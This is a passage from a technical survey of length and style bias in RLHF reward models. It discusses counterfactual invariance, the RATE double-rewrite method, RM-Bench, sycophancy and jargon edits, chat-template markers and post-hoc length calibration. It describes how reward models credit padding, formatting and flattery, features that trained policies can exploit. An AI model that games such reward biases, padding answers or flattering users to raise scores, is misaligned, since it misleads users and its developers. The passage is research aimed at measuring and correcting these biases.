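- A film reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes a text to match, so the label causes the text. An invariant predictor must then be independent of the feature *among texts with the same label*.

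The second condition also applies when the text causes the label and sample selection links the feature to the label, provided the feature carries no real information about the label.

Choosing the wrong condition can make a model worse. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that they carried a meaningless marker correlated with the star rating. The rating causes the text here, so the second condition is the right one. A model trained to satisfy it changed its prediction in 1.4% of cases when they flipped the marker. With the first condition, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and the model that achieved it was less accurate. On the original reviews, enforcing the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives.

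A rater reads two answers before picking one, so preference data seem to belong with the helpfulness votes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Their causal diagram has an arrow directly from length to the human label, representing raters' bias, and they train the reward model to give similar scores at every length. They also try a variant that does this separately for chosen and rejected answers.

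The condition fails in both cases where residualising fails, but for different reasons. With the strong and weak models, true quality is counterfactually invariant, because changing the length of an answer would not change its quality. But quality is correlated with length, so it would fail the condition. Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it discards more information than it needs to when a common cause links the feature to content the feature does not affect. In the completeness case, counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal. They note that an invariant predictor ignores content that the feature brings with it, even where that content is useful in every setting. They leave it to each analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious.

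A score can pass the test and still depend on length. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each answer, whether the long or the short version scores 1 and the other 0. The score is then independent of length, yet changing any answer from short to long flips it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often such flips occur. Similarly, a reward model that favoured long explanations and short code could have zero average correlation with length even though length affected every score.

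They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only things the feature does not affect. If the feature affects everything, the only invariant predictor is a constant. This is a worry for length, since halving an answer changes its examples, caveats and much of its reasoning.

### When features seldom vary separately

Complete answers are rarely succinct, and professional questions rarely get casual replies. As discussed earlier under overlap, this leaves little data for separating the two effects in each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how this affects a reward model.

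They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for how well it follows instructions. They set the true reward to a quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, used it to label pairs of answers, and hid the ratings from the reward model. The four training sets had 15,000 pairs each and differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The reward model was a small network on top of a frozen Llama-3-8B.

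| Correlation in the training pairs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In the conflicting pairs, one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. These pairs are harder even at a correlation of zero, so the effect of poor overlap is the fall in accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%, not the whole gap between the rows. That fall still removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. On an ordinary test with similar data, accuracy falls by only 1.7 points.

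The reason is that few training pairs show how to trade one quality against the other. If the rating differences follow a normal distribution, the two qualities conflict in 50% of pairs at a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve. Both features are real parts of quality here, so the experiment applies to length only by analogy. But if length and completeness are as strongly correlated in preference data, a reward model could easily reward length in place of completeness, and a standard benchmark would hardly show it.

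In another of their experiments, labellers judged answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the extreme setting, each group saw only its own kind of prompt, so there was no overlap, and all three reward models scored between 53% and 55% on the other group's prompts. One of the three was trained adversarially to remove information about the type of prompt. It scored 63.7% when prompts were independent of the labellers' aims. When aim and prompt matched 80% of the time, it scored 61.3% and the plain model scored 56.7%, so a better design can help when overlap is poor but not when there is none.

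### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the part of quality that comes with length from the part that doesn't. For an answer z to an instruction x they assume

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x).

Desirability is the probability that a judge finds the answer acceptable. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text can't be predicted from the instruction). Information mass grows with length, and they conclude that this is the main way length affects judgements.

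To test this, they prompted GPT-4 to answer in different styles and had GPT-4 compare the results with its ordinary answers. Answers copied out three times, which were longer but no more informative, lost more often than they won. Answers full of unrelated detail also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones, at similar levels of information mass. When the prompt changed only the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

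This is good evidence that GPT-4 does not simply count words, but weaker evidence that extra information is part of quality, because GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. The 70% could reflect better answers or GPT-4's preference for detail. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred a long answer to the question of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter one. The copying test doesn't isolate length either, since an answer that repeats itself three times is also strange, and Hu and colleagues attribute its losses to poor consistency.

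Making responses more complete can also make them worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a model against a rubric that mostly rewarded the presence of certain content. After this single training run, judges without the rubric rated the model about one point higher on a seven-point scale for completeness, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

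### When the user asks for a length or a style

When a user asks for one sentence or a thorough guide, length is part of what makes the answer good. Even without such a request, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and creative writing, so the effects of prompt and length on quality interact rather than add separately.

A simple formula shows what residualising does here. Let quality fall off with the squared distance from the length t that suits the prompt:

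q = −(L − t)² = −L² + 2tL − t².

With standardised lengths spread symmetrically around zero, the slope of quality on length is 2t. It is +1 for a prompt that calls for somewhat long answers (t = 0.5) and −1 for one that calls for somewhat short ones (t = −0.5). If both kinds are equally common, the average slope within prompts is zero, and a correction with one common slope does nothing. A developer might then estimate a separate slope for each prompt. Subtracting 2tL leaves −L² − t², which is highest at L = 0 for every prompt. The corrected reward favours answers of average length whatever the user asked for, so the more flexible correction does more harm than the common slope.

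*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models account for such requests. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same basic task, written by language models in styles that differ clearly in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, so that each answer is the right choice for one prompt. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. For maths and code, automatic checks confirmed that all the answers were correct.

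A reward that depended only on the answer would score exactly 50% on pairs from this benchmark and 25% on choosing the best of four, because each answer wins once and loses three times. Among 24 configurations of reward models and language-model judges, the best results were 70% on pairs and 49% on best-of-four. The model with the best pairwise result, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked answers the same way across three paraphrases of a request only 58% of the time.

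So current reward models take some account of what the user wants, but not reliably. Subtracting a fixed amount for length might improve these figures if a constant bias toward long answers outweighs the effect of the request, but it cannot make a model sensitive to the request if it isn't already. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items, so real requests may be easier or harder. Zhou and Li also did not train any policies on these rewards.

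### Contamination, quality or the user's choice

The case for treating length as contamination is stronger than the discussion so far may suggest. The reward model takes the whole text as input, so it can reward any good content that extra words add, such as the paragraph on drug interactions, without also rewarding length. A policy can also easily produce more words, and training can magnify a mild preference for longer answers, as it did on WebGPT. These are reasons to remove a direct bonus for length, but not the part of the slope that reflects better content.

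Some researchers who try to remove length effects concede points that support treating length as partly quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* lists as a limitation that human preferences may depend on length, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a comparison in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. But this position sets no limit on how strongly length should affect reward, so someone could defend any slope, however steep, as a sign of good content.

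Setting the value of length separately for each prompt avoids both problems in principle. That value depends on what the user needs for the question, so it can be positive for one prompt and negative for another. ALBM, a training method discussed later, takes a similar approach by adapting its correction to the prompt. In practice, most prompts don't state a length, and an expert and a beginner may type the same question. Someone must still judge what the prompt calls for, and that judge may share the bias.

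The prompt-based view seems the best account of quality, and it is compatible with the contamination view, which seems the best account of what to subtract from the reward. A developer can believe that the right length depends on the question and still want to remove any bonus an answer gets for words that don't help the user.

### Other features

The same reasoning applies to lists and markdown. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes moving two answers from their original question to an unrelated one and labelling the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful there, however it is formatted, so the reward model learns to credit formatting only when the content is relevant.

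Reward models usually err by scoring hedged answers too low, not too high. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one, and that human raters also dislike uncertainty. A regression could easily mislead here, because models hedge more on questions that are hard for them, which they also get wrong more often. Hedged answers may therefore be worse on average even though the hedge improves each of them.

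Stock openings can be informative by accident. To study flattery, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user guesses the correct answer, and added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs. The phrase is true for all of these prompts, but it is false whenever a user guesses wrong. Similarly, the style of the model that wrote a response may predict quality because strong models write that way, but copying the style does not make a weak model more accurate.

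| Feature | Nuisance when | Part of quality when |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The extra words repeat, pad or wander from the question | They add something the user needs, or the user asked for a long or short answer |
| Lists and markdown | They decorate thin content, break up an argument or appear where the software cannot display them | They make steps or comparisons easier to follow, or the user asked for them |
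| Hedging | It is routine, or covers claims that are well established | It matches real uncertainty and tells the user what is uncertain |
| Stock openings | They flatter, or restate the question | They answer the question directly, or courtesy suits the occasion |
| Author-model style | It only reveals which model wrote the answer | The user asked for that tone, or it makes the answer clearer |

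## Controlled edits: how much a feature itself moves the score

In the invented example with r = q + 0.5L, a regression on length gave a slope of 0.9 because longer answers also tended to be better. An experiment avoids this problem by padding an answer with words that contribute nothing, then scoring both versions. Quality q is the same in both, so it cancels when the scores are subtracted and doesn't need to be measured. The difference is the true bonus, 0.5 for each standard deviation of added length. Prompt difficulty and the strength of the model that wrote the answer cancel too, since both versions share them. Editing also solves the lack of overlap in natural data, which almost never contain the same answer at two lengths.

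An edit can change more than the feature being tested. If extra length raises the score by 0.5 points but the added words also make the answer 0.2 points worse, the measured effect is 0.3. This can happen even with a one-word edit. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored versions of the same sentence with different pronouns. In 34 of their 240 sentence templates, using "they" for one person also changed "was" to "were". One widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored "they" above the female pronoun in 76% of those pairs and in 54% of the others, so part of its apparent preference for neutral pronouns came from the change in verb.

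Most researchers use a language model to make the edits, but language models also make many unrequested changes, such as correcting typos, tidying the formatting and adding pleasantries.

### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel these side effects. For length, the procedure is:

1. Label each answer in a dataset as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
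3. Ask the model to rewrite the result back to the original length.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's. The original answer plays no part in this step.
5. Average the differences over all answers.

To see why this helps, split the score into A(w) + B(s). Here w is the feature (1 for long, 0 for short) and s is everything the rewriter might disturb, such as typos. Let a long original have side features s₀, its short rewrite s₁ and the second, long rewrite s₂. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives

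[A(1) − A(0)] + [B(s₀) − B(s₁)].

The second bracket is an error, for example the points that the original lost for its typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives

[A(1) − A(0)] + [B(s₂) − B(s₁)].

The rewriter has now processed both texts. If it changes the side features in the same way in both directions, the second bracket averages to zero.

One of the printed examples is a forum answer about first-person shooters, written without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.117. A longer rewrite, which also tidied the prose, scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite puts the effect of length at 0.038 points, while comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.007. Over all eight length examples in that set, which Reber and colleagues sampled at random, the average effect is 0.019 points with one rewrite and 0.002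 with two. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show that the side effects of rewriting can be larger.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that the side features add to the score separately from the feature under study. This could fail if a reward model penalized typos more in long answers. The double rewrite would then measure the effect of length among texts in the rewriter's style. This may matter little, since the policies being trained are also language models.

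The other assumption, that side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, is harder to accept for length. A language model usually adds detail when asked for a longer answer and drops some when asked for a shorter one, so the side changes don't cancel. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction partly defines the attribute, so their estimate is the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when they use it to make an answer longer. Anyone who wants to subtract only a bonus for padding needs a narrower edit.

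### RATE beside the naive estimates

The naive estimate is the average score of answers with the feature minus the average score of answers without it. Reber and colleagues compared it with their own method in cases where they knew roughly what the effect should be. In one, the feature was beginning with a vowel, which should not affect the score, and they added typos only to film reviews that had this feature. As the share of misspelt words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

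Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because it should ignore length, and increased the share of long reviews that were positive. The naive estimate of length's effect followed the correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted down, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM was designed to reduce several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX. Its length bias fell less than the naive estimates implied, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

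The evidence from Reber and colleagues supports the claim that naive comparisons overstate length bias in the models they tested. It doesn't support the broader claim they suggest, that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Naive averages mix answers to different prompts. Singhal and colleagues avoided this flaw by measuring correlations within each prompt, and they also studied older models.

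### Five features and what people preferred

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite to make pairs of answers and then asked people which version they preferred. They studied five features:

- length, meaning wordiness that adds little
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon that the question does not call for
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
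- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o wrote an answer, amplified the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions were about language-processing research.

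The table gives average results for four open reward models trained on the same preference data. The last two columns show the change in percentage points after the extra training described below, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Reward models preferring the amplified version | People preferring it | Change in the reward models' rate | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
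| Length | 60% | 34% | −15 (−30 to −1) | −3 (−18 to 11) |
| Structure | 90% | about the same | −10 (−20 to 0) | +5 (−5 to 15) |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | −26 (−39 to −13) | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people | about 50% | −8 (−23 to 7) | +4 (−11 to 19) |
| Vagueness | 61% | much lower | −30 (−43 to −17) | −23 (−36 to −9) |

Before the extra training, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39% of pairs on average, with about 13% disagreement for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, two voters who chose independently at rates of 48% and 21% would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models' choices between plain and jargon-heavy answers therefore did not help predict which one people would choose.

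Some of the disagreement comes from the human ratings, which are quite noisy for length. The agreement figures that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for pairs with a clear majority imply that all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs. The structure result may also be flawed, because the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for undoing structure should be, though this may be only a misprint.

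Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These chat models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people or the reward models did.

### Training on edited pairs

The training data contained some of these preferences in a weaker form. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

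To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer over the edited one. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature cut the average gap between the reward models' rates and people's from 20.5 points to 10.0. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together in a single run lowered their rates to 45%, 23% and 38.5%, respectively.

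Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the wordier version less often, but the improvement in agreement could easily be due to chance. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had already matched people on structure and had favored sycophantic responses less than people did.

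These pairs are likely to cause overcorrection. The added feature appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. The number of added pairs sets the strength of the correction, much as λ does in a fixed length penalty, and the method includes no rule for deciding how many are enough.

### Correctness against style in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers even when style favours the wrong ones. It has about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model passes a comparison if it scores the right answer higher.

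- Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style.
- Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A score unaffected by style would be equally accurate in all three settings. The results below date from October 2024, and newer reward models may do much better.

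| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but its hard accuracy, measured when the right answer is the plainer one, was close to 50%. A more elaborate style therefore raised its scores about as much as correctness did. Its hard accuracy was only 28% on maths and 31% on code. SOLAR, a chat model, did best by contrast when the right answer was the plainer one. The gap between easy and hard accuracy was 34 points for OffsetBias and 43 for FsfairX, which fits RATE's finding that OffsetBias only partly improved on its predecessor.

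Small differences in wording show the same thing. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

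However, GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so the two differ in content as well as style. In chat, the right answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 351 in detailed plain text. A hard comparison can therefore pair a short correct statement with a long answer that contains one error and much true information. Removing markdown may also have changed the content. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave the content alone, but it shortened the right answers to safety prompts from 385 tokens to 172, a large drop for removing markup alone. The gap between easy and hard accuracy includes some reward for completeness as well as for style. Fein and colleagues, discussed later, compare concise and verbose answers to school maths problems.

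### Chat-template markers

"Template" can mean the markers around a conversation, the wording of the task given to the reward model, or a stock phrase in the answer, and these affect scores differently.

Before a reward model reads a conversation, software adds special tokens to show where the text and its turns begin and end. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, removed some of these tokens and scored the same answers again. They measured how far an answer's score falls when the answer is paired with an unrelated prompt. A large fall means the score depends on whether the answer fits the prompt. With the tokens in place, the fall was between 3.2 and 3.7 standard deviations for four of the models and 1.1 for another, Tulu-3.

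Five of the models use an end-of-text marker. Removing it reduced the fall by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of them and by 0.57 in Tulu-3, so the scores depended much less on whether the answer fitted the question. Removing the start-of-text marker changed the fall by at most 0.12.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Standard training uses the network's output only at the last token, which is usually the end marker. In standard reward models, scores read halfway through each answer identified the better answer 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token. If the end marker is missing, the score comes from a position where the model was not trained to produce one.

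Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the training loss, one for differences between each token's score and the final score, and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. With the largest network, accuracy at the midpoint rose from 60% to 89%, and accuracy at the end stayed at about 93.5%.

The running score then becomes interpretable. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored an answer that had 10 in place of 8. The new model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the standard model's score fluctuated throughout. The new model also lowered its score when an answer continued to an eleventh number. A reward model trained this way might also depend less on the end marker, but these results do not test that.

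### The wording of the scoring task

Many tests of reward models present a sentence as the "answer" to a fixed request. Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked how much the request matters. In one of their tests, reward models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations. When each situation was given as the reply to "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", five leading reward models chose correctly 42% to 59% of the time. When the request was instead to describe a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%.

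The change was even larger for judgements of whether an action is morally acceptable. On properly matched pairs, one 70-billion-parameter model went from 39% to 99.6%, so the low figure was mostly due to an awkward question rather than poor moral judgement.

Some apparent biases also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a test of stereotypes, the model InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to about 13%. On the pronoun test, a similar instruction changed between 9% and 32% of decisions. Part of that is numerical noise, because scoring identical inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of decisions on the same test.

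### Stock openings

A phrase such as "Certainly!" or "You're absolutely right" is part of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce it. None of these experiments changes only the opening phrase. The sycophancy edits of Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest, but they also change the tone of the rest of the answer. On those pairs, the chat models used as judges favored flattery much more than people did, while the reward models did not. This matters if a developer uses a chat model to label preference pairs.

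Stock openings also show why RATE needs the second rewrite. In one example about seafood soup, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the sentiment of an answer that began with "Alright." Both of its rewrites began with "Certainly!" instead. Comparing the two rewrites excludes any effect of that new opening on the score, which a comparison between the original and one rewrite would include.

### When a template matters for training

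Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change which answers training favours. A template therefore affects training only if it varies among the answers being compared, or if its effect on the score depends on their content.

Stock openings appear in only some sampled answers. The end marker could vary too, for instance if some answers hit the token limit before producing it. The wording of the task is the same for both answers in a pair, so a constant offset from the wording would not have changed which answer scored higher. But accuracy rose from 39% to 99.6% in one case, so the wording must have changed how the reward model responded to the content, which subtracting a constant for each template cannot correct.

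Offsets matter more when developers use a reward model to filter a dataset, because filtering compares answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of answers, first using raw scores and then after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers. The subtraction didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but the average human helpfulness rating of the selected answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in that dataset had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this.

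### From a measured effect to a correction

An edit can show that a feature moves the score, but not whether it should, so the experiment also needs human votes on the same pairs. The reward models preferred structured answers in 90% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, so the high rate alone does not show a bias. The reward models were almost indifferent to jargon, which people clearly disliked, so a small effect can still be a fault. Human votes are not conclusive either, since people may choose a list because it looks organised and not because it helps them.

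An edit-based estimate of an unwanted effect is a better amount to subtract than a regression slope, provided the edits add words without adding anything useful. If the longer versions in the invented example also contained helpful detail worth 0.2 points, the estimate would be 0.7 instead of 0.5, and subtracting it would penalise long answers by 0.2 points at equal quality.

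## Regressing length and markdown out of finished scores

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects for length using only existing scores, whereas measuring a length bonus by editing requires new versions of many answers, all scored by the reward model. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of score against length, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. The residual becomes the new reward, so this is the most direct test of residualising. By the break-even condition derived earlier, the method should help when the length bonus is large and length has little to do with quality.

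### The decomposition and its assumption

Let c(x) be the feature of answer x, here its length in characters. Huang and colleagues write the score as

r(x) = r\*(x) + b(c(x)),

where r\* is the calibrated reward they want to recover and b is a bias that depends only on the feature. The score difference between two answers is then

r(x₁) − r(x₂) = [r\*(x₁) − r\*(x₂)] + [b(c(x₁)) − b(c(x₂))].

To separate the two brackets they assume that, for every pair of lengths c₁ and c₂,

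E[r\*(x₁) − r\*(x₂) | c(x₁) = c₁, c(x₂) = c₂] = 0.

The method assumes that across all pairs in which one answer has 400 characters and the other 1,200, neither length is better on average, though one answer may be much better in any given pair. If so, any average gap in score between the two lengths is bias. The method also assumes that the bias changes slowly with length and that the data contain answers at nearly every length, so that answers of similar length can substitute for each other.

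### Two ways to estimate the bias

The simpler estimator is a local average. For each answer, take all answers whose length is within some distance d of its own and subtract their mean score. Huang and colleagues set d to the average length difference within a pair. An invented example shows the effect:

| Answer | Length | Score | Mean score near that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
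| Short | 400 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Long | 1,200 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The long answer led by 0.3 points. Answers of its length usually lead by 0.6, so after the correction it trails by 0.3.

A local average is sensitive to d, and some lengths have few answers nearby. The second estimator, locally weighted regression, fits a straight line around each answer. Each fit uses a fixed fraction of the answers, those nearest in length, and weights each by (1 − (distance/largest distance)³)³. An answer halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way gets 0.02. The line's value at the answer's length is the estimated bias. The procedure then repeats with less weight on answers far from the fitted curve, so that a few outliers don't distort it. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

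### If longer answers are better on average

Like the straight line in the earlier example, the curve removes any average difference in quality that goes with length. Suppose that 0.4 of the usual 0.6-point gap in the table reflects better content and 0.2 is a length bonus. The long answer is then truly better by 0.1 points, but the correction still ranks it 0.3 points behind. To rank first, it would have to beat the typical answer of its length by more than the short answer beats the typical short answer. If longer answers are *worse* on average, the correction leaves them with too much credit.

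Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for instance if every prompt asks for a concise answer. They add a multiplier so that a user who knows how length and quality are related can subtract more or less of the curve, but the user can't learn that relationship from the scores.

The assumption is also about pairs of answers to the same prompt, but the curve is estimated from the scores of all prompts together. In the earlier table about Mongolia and vaccines, a pooled curve would rise with length even if all the answers to each prompt were equally good. Regressing score differences on length differences would avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues do that when they correct GPT-4's pairwise judgements, but not when they correct reward models.

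### Thirty-three reward models on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct when it scores the better one higher. Huang and colleagues took the published scores of 33 reward models from August 2024 and fitted a separate curve for each model, using all 5,970 answers. A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

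Locally weighted regression raised this figure by about 2.9 points on average. The 3.11-point gain in the abstract comes from a variant that first subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and then fits the curve. Five models got worse with the curve alone and four with the combined method, by at most about a point. The results changed little when the fraction of data in each neighbourhood varied from a tenth to the whole.

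The mean absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, compared with 0.209 with the fixed penalty alone. As explained earlier, fitting the curve almost guarantees such a fall, whether the curve removes bias or quality.

The rise in accuracy is better evidence, because the fit never used the labels for which answer is better. But Huang and colleagues report that picking the shorter answer on this benchmark is right 60% of the time, and 90% of the time on the hard chat questions. Their zero-difference assumption therefore fails on their own test set, and a correction that favours shorter answers can gain accuracy by using length as a clue. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve worked better than subtracting it once, which they explain by noting that the ideal correlation with length is slightly negative here. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites artefacts in the data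 and top scores above 95% as reasons to stop using RewardBench for leading reward models.

The bias could be reversed on a different benchmark. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), where most answers are 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, short answers are more often rejected because the tasks require detail. The same correction could easily lower accuracy there, even for a reward model that does reward length itself.

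Some of the RewardBench gain probably comes from removing bias. The models with the strongest preference for length improved most on hard chat (correlation 0.76), and the correction reversed few choices for models with little length preference. Both patterns would be expected if the curve removed a real length bonus, but a benchmark that favours short answers would also produce the first.

### Fitting and correcting the same answers

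Huang and colleagues did not use cross-fitting, so they fitted the curve to the same answers whose scores it then corrected. The risk of overfitting is small here because each local fit on RewardBench used 90% of the 5,970 answers, and a typical answer had well under 1% of the influence on its own correction.

A curve fitted on some prompts could still be wrong for others. Fein and colleagues tested this by fitting and evaluating on separate prompts. The mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the pooled relation carries over to new prompts. However, the correlation within prompts didn't disappear. Cross-fitting would not fix the pooling or the assumption about quality.

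### Ranking 184 language models

A reward model can also rank language models. AlpacaEval holds answers from 184 models to 805 instructions. For each answer, Huang and colleagues took the difference between its reward score and that of a baseline GPT-4 answer, and converted this into a probability of winning with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then averaged each model's probabilities over the instructions. They used eight open reward models that clearly favoured length, and left out two others they had examined because those showed little bias.

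After correction, the rankings agreed better overall with AlpacaEval's own leaderboard and with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. One corrected reward model, FsfairX, reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with AlpacaEval and 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena. The AlpacaEval ranking already adjusts for length, so some of the agreement with it comes from both rankings making the same kind of correction. The ordinary Arena ranking doesn't adjust for length, so the better agreement with it is probably the strongest evidence in the paper that the curve removes something people don't value. But these rankings average over hundreds of prompts, so they are weak evidence of whether the corrected score picks the right answer to any one prompt.

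Huang and colleagues also asked five models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, and measured how much the win rate changed. A lower figure means a model can gain less by changing its style. Across the eight reward models, the figure was between 9% and 12% with the curve and between 12% and 38% with the fixed penalty. Adding the penalty to the curve had given the best result on RewardBench, but on this measure it did worse than the curve alone for seven of the eight reward models, in one case raising the figure from 9.0% to 25.6%, and made no difference for the other.

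The fixed penalty does badly here because reward models use different scales. Subtracting one point per 1,000 characters is severe if scores differ by two points and trivial if they differ by 200. The curve's clearest practical advantage is that it adapts to each reward model's scale without tuning.

### Training policies on the corrected scores

In the third experiment, Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B each generated five answers per prompt for about 60,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest. The experiment paired each policy with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, for four pairings in total.

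| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original → corrected | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 41.8% → 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama, GRM | 41.0% → 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
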